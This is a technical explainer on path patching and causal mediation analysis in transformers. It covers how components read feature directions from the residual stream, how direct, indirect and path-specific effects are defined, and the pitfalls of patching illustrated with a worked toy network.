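# Path patching and causal mediation for finding which transformer components read a feature

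## Background: how transformer components read from and write to the residual stream

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it would continue the text. To compute these scores, the model keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position and changes it layer by layer. Some properties of the text, such as its sentiment or the truth of a statement, correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Path patching and causal mediation analysis rely on the connections between the model's parts to find which parts respond to such a direction and whether the output depends on their response.

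### The residual stream as a running sum

The vector at each position is the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table. Every attention head and every MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then adds its own output to it. Writing $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, one layer of a standard modern transformer computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

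$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h'_\ell))$$

where Norm is a rescaling step. Substituting each layer into the next gives $h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k \le \ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)$: the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything that earlier components have added.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a component in layer 20 can directly read the output of a component in layer 3, because the layers in between only add to the stream and don't change what is already there. That output persists until a later component adds its negative, and they saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. They also note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have already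 written to the stream.

*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes designs in which each layer reads a learned weighted sum of earlier outputs instead of the plain sum. The equations above need changing for these designs.

### What each component takes from the stream

In this literature, a component reads from the residual stream by multiplying the stream vector by a learned weight matrix, and writes to the stream by adding a vector to it. Different kinds of components have different numbers of these input matrices and use the results differently.

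An attention head moves information between positions, and it has three inputs. Let $x_t$ be the normalised stream at position $t$. The head computes a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$ at the position it will write to, and a key $k_s = W_K x_s$ and a value $v_s = W_V x_s$ at that position and every earlier one. Its output at position $t$ is

$$W_O \sum_s A_{ts} v_s, \qquad A_{ts} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)$$

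where $D_h$ is the length of the query vector and the softmax turns the products into positive weights that sum to one. Elhage and colleagues divide this computation into two circuits. The QK circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, decides where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, decides what it copies from there.

A direction can therefore enter a head through its query, key, or value matrix. Suppose the stream at the word "awful" has a large coordinate along a sentiment direction. If the value matrix responds to that direction, the head copies something about sentiment to the positions that attend to "awful". If the key matrix responds to it, it changes how much later positions attend to "awful", but what they receive may have nothing to do with sentiment. With the attention weights held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its input, whereas a change in the query or key passes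 through the softmax. In models with grouped-query attention, such as Llama 3, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, so a direction that enters the keys does so for every head in the group.

An MLP layer works on each position separately. In the basic design, neuron $j$ computes an activation $a_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$ and adds $a_j o_j$ to the stream, where $w_j$ holds its input weights, $o_j$ its output weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Because of $\sigma$, the same change in the input can have a large effect in one text and none in another. For example, the ReLU function returns zero for every negative number, so a neuron's output does not change while $w_j \cdot x + b_j$ stays below zero. Many current models use a gated design (SwiGLU), in which each neuron has two input weight vectors, called the gate and up weights, and multiplies the two results.

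The last reader is the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row $u_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. It turns the final stream vector into scores, or logits:

$$z_v = u_v \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h_L)$$

A softmax over the logits gives the next-token probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, the unembedding can directly read something a component wrote many layers earlier.

Components may read a residual stream coordinate only weakly even when its value is large, so size alone cannot identify which components read it. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) studied massive activations, a handful of stream coordinates whose values exceed the others by orders of magnitude, in three Llama models and Qwen3 1.7B. These coordinates remain large after normalisation, but the query, value and MLP input matrices give them unusually small weights and so read them weakly.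 In the 1.28-billion-parameter Llama model, the typical massive coordinate gets about a third of the average squared weight in the value matrix of the layer that responds to it least. The difference was much weaker for the key matrices.

### Normalisation

Before each read, the model normalises the stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, the variant in the Llama models, only divides by the root mean square and applies the gain. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can fold every step except the division into the weights that come next. The division scales the vector by a single number that depends on all of its entries.

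That number gives every direction a small influence on every reader. Let $w$ be the input weights of some neuron, with the gain folded in, and let $d$ be a direction of length one. If one adds $\alpha d$ to the stream, then under RMSNorm the neuron receives

$$\sqrt{D}\;\frac{w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot d)}{\sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2 + 2\alpha\,(d \cdot h) + \alpha^2}}$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions. The term $\alpha\,(w \cdot d)$ is reading in the ordinary sense, and it vanishes when the weights are orthogonal to the direction. The denominator changes regardless, and by the same factor for all components that read the stream at that position. Suppose the stream had no component along $d$ to begin with. Adding a tenth of the stream's length then shrinks every orthogonal read by about 0.5 per cent, which is negligible for most purposes. Adding the full length shrinks it by 29 per cent,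 which is not. Taken literally, this would make every component a reader of every direction, and some tracing methods hold the denominator at its recorded value for this reason.

The division also affects the logits. *READ* (2026), a paper on attribution in a video classifier, observes that the classifier's final score depends on the stream vector's direction and not its length, so an input that only lengthens the vector should get no credit for the score. The score was insensitive to the part of the readout direction that lay along the stream, which made up between 32 and 44 per cent of the whole. The classifier is not a language transformer, but it reads its stream through the same kind of division.

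### Feature directions, and why decoding is not use

A feature direction is a unit vector $d$ whose coordinate, $d \cdot h$, tracks some property of the text. The simplest way to find one, called a difference of means, is to average the stream vectors over texts that have the property, subtract the average over texts that lack it, and scale the result to length one. A linear probe is a classifier or regression that predicts the property from the stream, and its weight vector gives the direction. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained, without labels, to reconstruct stream vectors from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction.

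A direction found in one of these ways may be only part of the model's representation of the property. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of refusal in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. One direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing a request, but there may be other structures that also matter for refusal and that no one has identified.

A more basic difficulty is that a probe shows only that an outside observer can recover a property from the stream, not whether any later component does. In an early test of this, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed the probed information and measured how the model's predictions changed. High probing accuracy did not mean that the predictions depended on the information.

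In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) took 8,000 residual stream vectors from layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, each at the last token of a person's name, and fitted linear regressions to predict the person's birth year. An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the years better than a ridge probe, which penalises large weights (mean squared error 0.07 against 0.25, with the years scaled to unit variance). They then ran the model on one person's name, replaced the coordinate along the probe's direction with its value for a second person, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved to the second person's. But with the least-squares direction the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge direction reduced it to 7.1, and a direction they trained on the intervention itself reduced it to 6.4.

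This follows from the regression formula, in which the probe's weight along each principal axis of the data is the covariance with the target divided by the variance plus a penalty. Without the penalty, a tiny, accidental covariance can produce a very large weight on an axis along which the stream hardly varies. Testing the probe on new names would have revealed the problem here, since the least-squares error rose to 0.38 and the ridge error only to 0.28. The same test would have missed it in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, where the least-squares probe also did better on held-out data, but changing the stream along its directions still had almost no effect on the output.

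A direction can influence the output even if most of its components do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse-autoencoder features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing features that were on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that were only on the probe-aligned list and 1 per cent for random features. The first group was selected partly for the answer's sensitivity to it, which explains some of its larger effect, so the low figure for the probe-only features is more informative. Kumar and Prasad (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, found a related problem in arithmetic. Nearly every concept they tested was decodable,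 but the directions for different concepts overlapped substantially, so a successful probe may be detecting a neighbouring concept.

### Activation patching

The birth-year experiment is an example of activation patching. In this method, we replace an activation in one run of the model (the base run) with its value from another run (the source run), recompute everything after it, and observe the output. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, describes activation patching as an application of causal mediation analysis, in which we set an intermediate variable to the value it would have had under a different input.

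In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used two prompts that differ in one word. Both begin with two statements about cities, correctly labelled TRUE and FALSE. The base prompt then ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and the source prompt replaces "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true. Marks and Tegmark ran LLaMA-2-13B on the source prompt and saved the residual stream at every layer and position. They then ran the base prompt many times, each time replacing the stream vector at one layer and position with the saved one, and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. The replacement had an effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement including its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the stream already encodes the answer. They thought the second group was the most likely to represent truth, so they looked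 for a direction there. A difference-of-means direction classified statements about as accurately as one found by logistic regression, and had more influence on the model's output.

Their measure was $\log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE})$. The two probabilities share a denominator, which cancels, so this equals the logit difference:

$$z_{\text{TRUE}} - z_{\text{FALSE}} = (u_{\text{TRUE}} - u_{\text{FALSE}}) \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h_L)$$

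Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference over probabilities. Apart from normalisation, it is linear in the final residual stream, so the components' contributions add up, and anything that raises both answers' logits equally cancels out. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, a patch that merely damages the model pushes the two logits towards equality, which can look like progress towards the right answer if the base run strongly favoured the wrong one.

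To patch a feature direction instead of the whole vector, one replaces a single coordinate and leaves the rest of the base run's stream as it was:

$$h_{\text{base}} \;\leftarrow\; h_{\text{base}} + (d \cdot h_{\text{source}} - d \cdot h_{\text{base}})\, d$$

If the logit difference changes, the output depends on that coordinate in some way, but the experiment does not identify the components responsible. Suppose the swap raises the logit difference by 2. In one possible model, an MLP neuron reads the direction and writes a different vector, which a later attention head copies to the final position. That head's weights do not respond to the original direction. In another possible model, the head reads the direction itself and the neuron's output does not affect the answer. The swap can raise the logit difference by 2 in both models, and both components change their outputs in each, so listing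 the components that changed does not distinguish the models either. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of the same confusion in *Weight Patching*, noting that a module can look critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier ones. After a swap at layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, about 24 layers still have to run, each with 32 heads, and any of those heads may be reading the direction or only responding to what another component computed from it.

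## Stating the question: direct and indirect use of a direction

A component can read a direction directly from the residual stream without the output depending on that reading. For example, a head may read the direction and write a vector that no later component uses. Causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that divides the effect of one variable on another among the routes between them, has definitions that distinguish whether a component reads the direction from whether the output depends on that reading.

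### A toy network

A network with one attention head and one MLP layer is enough to show where the difficulties lie. Let $x$ be the coordinate of the feature direction. Head A reads it and writes $a$ along another direction of the stream. MLP B reads both directions, and the output $y$ reads $x$ and B's result:

$$a = 2x, \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + a - 1), \qquad y = 0.5x + b$$

The output has no weight on $a$, so A can influence $y$ only through B. With $x = 0$, B's ReLU receives −1 and returns zero, so $y = 0$. With $x = 1$, A writes 2, B's ReLU receives 2, and $y = 2.5$. The change in $x$ reaches the output along three paths, one direct, one through B, and one through A and then B. B therefore receives the direction twice, once directly and once after A has transformed it.

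### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) explains the terms with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease being treated. Aspirin is therefore a mediator, and the drug's direct effect is the part of its effect that does not pass through the aspirin. In a transformer, the coordinate corresponds to the drug, one component's output to the aspirin, and the logit difference to recovery.

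Let $y(x, m)$ be the output when the coordinate is $x$ and the component's output is $m$, and let $m(x)$ be the value that the component computes for itself when the coordinate is $x$. For a change from $x_0$ to $x_1$, the effects are:

$$\text{Total} = y(x_1, m(x_1)) - y(x_0, m(x_0))$$

$$\text{Controlled direct} = y(x_1, m) - y(x_0, m) \quad \text{for some chosen } m$$

$$\text{Natural direct} = y(x_1, m(x_0)) - y(x_0, m(x_0))$$

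$$\text{Natural indirect} = y(x_0, m(x_1)) - y(x_0, m(x_0))$$

A path-specific effect generalises these: the change travels along chosen paths only. Each effect corresponds to an operation on a transformer.

| Effect | Operation | Toy network, with A as the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Swap the coordinate and recompute everything | 2.5 |
| Controlled direct | Swap the coordinate and hold A at a chosen value | 0.5 if $a = 0$; 1.5 if $a = 1$ |
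| Natural direct | Swap the coordinate and freeze A at its value from before the swap | 0.5 |
| Natural indirect | Leave the coordinate alone and give A the output it has after the swap | 1 |
| Path-specific | Send the swapped coordinate along chosen edges only | Depends on the path |

The controlled direct effect depends on the value at which one holds the mediator. Setting A's output to 0 gives an effect of 0.5, whereas setting it to 1, its average over the two runs, gives 1.5. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug. The controlled direct effect is not zero if one holds aspirin at a sufficient dose.

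The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding variables constant cannot block the direct route. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken if given the drug. In a transformer, this means leaving the coordinate at its old value and patching in the component's output from a run where the coordinate has its new value. That run should be the base run with only that coordinate changed. In the full source run, a head's output reflects every difference between the two prompts, so patching it in would measure the effect of more than the direction. The toy network has no input besides $x$, so its full source run is the same as its base run with the coordinate changed.

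"Direct" in these definitions means only "not through the chosen mediator". With A as the mediator, the direct effect includes anything B does with $x$. With B as the mediator, the natural direct effect is 0.5 and the natural indirect effect is 2. These add up to the total effect because $y$ is linear in $x$ and $b$. But the indirect effect includes both B's direct and indirect reading of $x$, and replacing B's output cannot separate them.

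### Why a network permits exact answers

Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine. To find a drug's natural direct effect, researchers would have to give each patient the drug while holding their aspirin at the amount they would have taken without the drug. Robins and Greenland pointed out in 1992 that this requires testing the same people both with and without the drug, which is rarely feasible. Randomising the drug is not enough, because patients still choose how much aspirin to take, and whatever influences that choice may also affect their recovery.

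Studies of people therefore rely on assumptions. In *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators*, Abécassis, Zenati and colleagues (2025) used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to estimate how conditions such as hypertension affect cognition. They found that a substantial part of the effect runs through changes in brain structure. Such an estimate is valid only if no unmeasured factor influences both brain structure and cognition, and no earlier consequence of hypertension influences both.

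A network has neither problem, because we can run the same prompt repeatedly with any activation set to any value, and nothing outside the computation affects the result. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) used this advantage when it brought mediation analysis to language models.

Vig et al. (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2. For the prompt "The nurse said that", they divided the probability of "he" (about 3.1 per cent) by that of "she" (22.4 per cent) to get 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They reported effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to its value for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its value for "nurse". Their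 "neurons" were the coordinates of each layer's output vector at the profession word, so the experiment resembles patching the residual stream one axis at a time.

For attention heads, they used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, changed "she" to "he", and treated each head's attention weights as the mediator. In GPT-2 small, replacing the weights of 10 heads had as large an effect as replacing those of all 144. The sum of the single heads' effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7 to 11.3 per cent across model sizes. The direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect.

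For the neurons in GPT-2 small, by contrast, the separate effects summed to 4.0, but replacing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons work synergistically. However, much of the gap may come from their measure, which is the proportional change in a ratio of two probabilities. That ratio is the exponential of the logit difference, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. An effect of 112.3 means the ratio grew by a factor of 113.3, and the natural logarithm of 113.3 is about 4.7, not far from 4.0. The comparison is rough because the reported effects are averages over many prompts.

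The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) credits the work of Vig and colleagues with popularising causal methods in interpretability. It measured the effect of a head or neuron as a whole, without separating the routes by which the change reached that component. Vig and colleagues named path-specific effects as a promising next step.

### Effects along single paths

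Pearl defines a path-specific effect by giving new values to the inputs on the chosen path and keeping the old values for all other inputs. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) illustrates this with a nicotine patch. Smoking exposes a person to both smoke and nicotine. Someone who wears a patch gets as much nicotine as a smoker but no more smoke than a non-smoker, which removes any effect that needs smoke.

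To isolate the path from $x$ through A and B, we give A the new coordinate, so it writes 2. B receives this 2 but still receives the old $x = 0$, so it returns $\mathrm{ReLU}(0 + 2 - 1) = 1$. The output receives this 1 and the old $x$, so $y = 1$. The remaining combinations follow in the same way:

| What B receives | $b$ | $y$ if the output receives $x = 0$ | $y$ if the output receives $x = 1$ |
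|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0,\ a = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $x = 1,\ a = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $x = 0,\ a = 2$ | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| $x = 1,\ a = 2$ | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

B and the output can receive different values of $x$ in the same run, but nothing equivalent can be done with a patient. Suppose the output also read $a$, as an unembedding usually can. Isolating the path through A and B would then require B to receive $a = 2$ while the output received $a = 0$. Pearl notes that such an effect cannot be recovered from data on people, even in models without hidden common causes, because it gives one variable two values at once. In a transformer, each component reads the stream separately, so we can give each a different version. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) does this for arbitrary sets of paths and describes the result as a deterministic version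 of Pearl's path-specific effect.

### Why the path effects do not add up

We can measure a path by switching on only that path in the run with $x = 0$, which we call patching in, or by switching off only that path in the run with $x = 1$, which we call patching out. Patching out swaps the roles of the two runs, so the run with $x = 1$ becomes the base run.

| Path | Switched on alone | Switched off alone |
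|---|---|---|
| $x$ → output | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x$ → B → output | 0 | 1 |
| $x$ → A → B → output | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Neither sum equals the total effect of 2.5, because two of the paths meet at B's threshold. Opening only B's direct path adds 0 and opening only the path through A adds 1, but opening both adds 2. The extra 1 is an interaction that exists only when both paths carry the change. Patching in misses it because only one path is open at a time, while patching out counts it twice because closing either path removes it. Adding 1 to the patching-in sum of 1.5, or subtracting 1 from the patching-out sum of 3.5, gives the total of 2.5. The path straight to the output bypasses the threshold, so its effect is the same whether it is patched in or out.

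The threshold also means that patching $x$ in B's input reveals B's direct reading in only one of the two runs. In the run with $x = 0$, A writes nothing, so raising $x$ to 1 in B's input only moves the ReLU's input from −1 to 0, and the ReLU returns zero for both. Someone who tried only this patch would wrongly conclude that B does not read the direction directly. In the run with $x = 1$, A's contribution keeps the ReLU above its threshold, so returning $x$ to 0 in B's input lowers $b$ from 2 to 1.

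Pearl proved that the total effect of a change is exactly its natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. With A as the mediator, moving $x$ from 0 to 1 has a natural indirect effect of 1, and moving it back with A frozen at 2 has a natural direct effect of −1.5, so the total is 1 − (−1.5) = 2.5. This division assigns the whole interaction to the direct effect. Taking the direct effect from the original change and the indirect effect from the reverse change assigns the interaction to the indirect effect instead, and the total is 0.5 − (−2) = 2.5.

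Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, object to this dependence on the starting point. In their invented example, the harm of smoking more runs entirely through blood pressure, while the benefit of smoking less does not run through it at all. They propose moving the treatment in tiny steps and adding up the direct and indirect effects of each step. In the toy network, B stays inactive until $x$ reaches one third, so their method gives about 1.17 for the routes that avoid A and 1.33 for the route through A, which do sum to 2.5. However, the result depends on intermediate coordinates that occur in neither run. It also no longer shows whether a path is enough by itself or whether the output needs it.

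### Patching in and patching out in real models

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain how patching in differs from patching out. They call patching in "denoising" and patching out "noising", because the run that shows the behaviour usually uses a clean prompt and the other run a corrupted one. If a component responds only when both of its inputs are present (an AND gate), restoring one input has no effect, while removing either one breaks the behaviour. If one input is enough (an OR gate), restoring either one brings the behaviour back, and removing just one has no effect.

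B's direct reading resembles an input to an AND gate, because it has no effect without A. If B's output instead levels off at 1, so that $b = \min(x + a, 1)$, B acts as an OR gate. Switching on either of its two paths alone then raises $b$ by 1, and switching off either one alone leaves $b$ unchanged. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third case, the ADDER gate, which sums its inputs. They prove that noising recovers all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates, while denoising recovers all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates but not of AND gates. A search that uses only noising or only denoising will therefore miss some readers.

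How much this matters in practice depends on the model and the prompts. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured it for every attention head in GPT-2 small on a task called indirect object identification. Given a text such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". The corrupted prompts used three different names, so no name was repeated. For each head, Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated the interaction as

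$$\text{INT} = y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{patched in}} - y_{\text{patched out}} + y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

which gives 2.5 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1 for head A in the toy network.

Patching in head 9 of layer 9, which copies the correct name to the output, had an effect of 2.575, while patching it out had an effect of only 0.294. By contrast, nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked among the top 26 by patching out, but only one of them did by patching in. Like B's direct reading, these heads contribute little unless other components are also processing the clean prompt.

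Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show that the interaction can be no larger than the product of the change in the component's output, the change in everything that bypasses the component, and the greatest curvature of the rest of the model between the runs. Prompts that differ only slightly should therefore produce little interaction. In a subject-verb agreement task where one word changes from singular to plural, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.51 with the three-name prompts, and only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Swapping one coordinate is usually a smaller change than replacing a prompt, so it may produce less interaction, but in the toy network a single threshold is enough to produce some.

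Components can also interact when they are removed as a group. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing eleven name-copying heads and their backups together had an effect of 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). For a random set of the same number of heads, the effects were approximately additive.

Pearl's natural indirect effect corresponds to patching in. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call that the pure indirect effect and use "natural indirect effect" for patching out. A reported "natural indirect effect" for head A could therefore be either 1 or 2.

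### Reading and use are separate measurements

To test whether B reads the direction, one changes $x$ in B's input, leaves $a$ alone and observes $b$. To test whether the output depends on that reading, one makes the same change and observes $y$. The two tests agree in the toy network because the output adds $b$ with a weight of 1, but small changes to the network make their results differ.

Suppose B's threshold were 3 instead of 1. Head A would still read the direction and write 2, but B would return zero in both runs, so A's reading would not affect $y$, which would change by only 0.5. If B instead kept its threshold of 1 but ignored $x$, so that $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$, the output would still depend on B, but B would respond only to what A wrote.

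When $x$ rises from 0 to 1 in B's input, the input to the ReLU always rises by 1, but B's output changes only in some contexts. A test of reading that measures only the output can therefore miss that B's weights respond to the direction in every context. Later components receive only B's output, so this report calls B a reader only in contexts where its output changes.

### What an answer has to specify

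An effect has a definite value only for a particular pair of runs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) accept that one can calculate a component's effect exactly for a fixed input and a fixed corruption. But they found that the exact scores of connections in GPT-2 small varied strongly between prompts for the same task, and they argue against treating such a score as a fixed property of the component. The toy network shows why the score can depend on the inputs. If $x$ moves from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, B's ReLU stays above its threshold throughout. The three paths, each switched on alone, then contribute 0.5, 1 and 2, which add up to the total of 3.5, and B's direct reading shows up whether its path is switched on alone or switched off alone.

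The value also depends on which components one freezes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced the components behind indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, froze the other attention heads but recomputed the MLP layers and the normalisation. A head's "direct" effect on the output therefore included anything that later MLP layers did with the head's output. The same rule in the toy network would freeze A and recompute B. Swapping $x$ would then change $y$ by 0.5 when starting from $x = 0$ and by 1.5 when starting from $x = 1$. If B were also frozen, the change would be 0.5 in both cases.

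Freezing later components can even reverse which group of heads has the larger effect. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched out the main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small and, separately, the backup heads that can take over from them. When all later components were free to respond, the main heads had an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. When the researchers held varying sets of later components at their clean values, so that these could not compensate, the main heads had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Leaving later components free measures what the model loses overall when a group of heads fails, whereas holding them fixed measures what the group contributes in the clean run.

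A complete statement therefore gives the base run, everything we froze, and the paths left open to the change. For B's direct reading, if we start from the run with $x = 1$, freeze A at 2, and keep $x = 1$ in the output's input, then setting $x$ to 0 in B's input alone lowers $y$ by 1. If we start from the run with $x = 0$, freeze A at 0, and keep $x = 0$ in the output's input, then setting $x$ to 1 in B's input alone leaves $y$ unchanged.

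## Choosing the direction and the change made to it

In the toy network, the only change was moving $x$ from one fixed value to another. In a language model, the coordinate $d \cdot h$ takes a range of values, and which components respond can depend on the new value. The choice of direction also matters. Patching some directions changes the output even though the model does not use them on ordinary text, and a search for their readers would find components that respond only in the experiment.

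### Four ways to change a coordinate

Each of the usual changes adds a multiple of $d$ to the residual stream vector at one layer and position, so the part of the vector orthogonal to $d$ stays the same.

| Change | New stream vector | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | $h_{\text{base}} + d\,d^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$ | Whether the output depends on the difference between these two prompts along $d$ |
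| Set to the mean | $h + (\bar{c} - d^\top h)\,d$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average coordinate over many texts | Whether the output depends on how this text differs from an average one |
| Remove | $h - (d^\top h)\,d$ | Whether the output depends on the stream having any component along $d$ |
| Add | $h + \alpha d$ | Whether more or less of the direction can move the output |

Suppose the coordinate along a truth direction is about 12 for true statements and about 8 for false ones. Starting from a true statement, swapping in the coordinate from a false one lowers it to 8, a value that later layers often receive. Setting it to the mean gives 10, which is typical of neither kind of statement. Removing the direction gives 0, far below any value that occurs. Removal therefore erases both the difference between true and false statements and an offset of at least 8 that all statements share. Later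 components may depend on that offset much like a bias term, so a change in the output could come from either loss. Addition with $\alpha = -4$ lowers the coordinate to 8, as the swap does, while $\alpha = -20$ lowers it to −8.

The swap is usually best for finding readers because it changes the coordinate by an amount that real prompts produce. Setting the coordinate to its mean is useful when no suitable source prompt exists.

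### Values outside the normal range

An unusual value can activate a component that ordinary text never activates. Suppose the toy network had another neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 3)$, that added its result to the output. This neuron would return zero while $x$ stayed between 0 and 1. Adding 5 to $x$ would make it fire, and it would then look like a reader that the output depends on.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such a route a hidden pathway. They contrast it with harmless departures from the normal range, which don't affect later computation. They prove that a swap can leave the normal range even when both coordinates are normal. For example, suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, with the source at $(r, 0)$ and the base at $(0, r)$. Replacing the base's first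 coordinate with the source's gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. They also measured such departures in language models for interventions using differences of means, sparse autoencoders and learned subspaces.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that moving a layer 1 activation gradually towards another activation hardly changes the last layer and the predictions at first, and then changes them sharply. A small addition can therefore miss components that would respond to a full swap.

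### Learned directions and the subspace illusion

A difference of means or a probe gives a direction without running any intervention. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead uses interventions to search for a direction whose swap has the desired effect. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). For each pair of prompts, DAS swaps the coordinate along the current direction, runs the rest of the model, and computes a loss that is low when the model gives the answer expected after the swap. Gradient descent adjusts the direction while the model's weights stay fixed. The general form learns a rotation of the whole vector and swaps several of the rotated coordinates. A later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to swap. The usual score is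 interchange accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the patched model gives the expected answer.

A perfect score does not prove what a subspace represents. In the original experiments, one subspace perfectly matched lexical entailment (whether one word implies another), but Geiger and colleagues could split it into parts that represented the identities of the words.

There is a further problem, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call an interpretability illusion. A swap along a direction $v$ changes the output if the coordinate differs between the two prompts and if changing it affects later computation. Nothing requires the same part of $v$ to meet both conditions. Their example is a network with three hidden values:

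$$h = x\,(1, 0, 1), \qquad y = (0, 2, 1) \cdot h$$

The output equals $x$, which reaches it through the third value. The first value varies with $x$ but has zero weight in the output, so it is disconnected. The second has a weight of 2 but is always zero, so it is dormant. We swap the coordinate along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant values, from a source run with $x = 5$ into a base run with $x = 1$. The hidden vectors are $(5, 0, 5)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, so their coordinates along $v$ differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, entirely because of the disconnected value. Adding $4/\sqrt{2}$ times $v$ to the base vector adds $(2, 2, 0)$, which raises the dormant value from 0 to 2. The hidden vector becomes $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the source run's output, even though the third value, which normally carries $x$, is still 1.

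Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read this and copy the right name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, and earlier work found that it contributes little. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on what it writes.

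DAS nevertheless found a direction in those activations, and swapping the activations along it reduced the logit difference between the two names by 46.7 per cent on average. Replacing all of the MLP's activations instead raised the difference by 8 per cent. When Makelov and colleagues kept only the part of the direction that can affect the MLP's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5 per cent. They could find an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which suggests that such a direction exists mainly because of the layer's position in the network rather than what the layer has learned.

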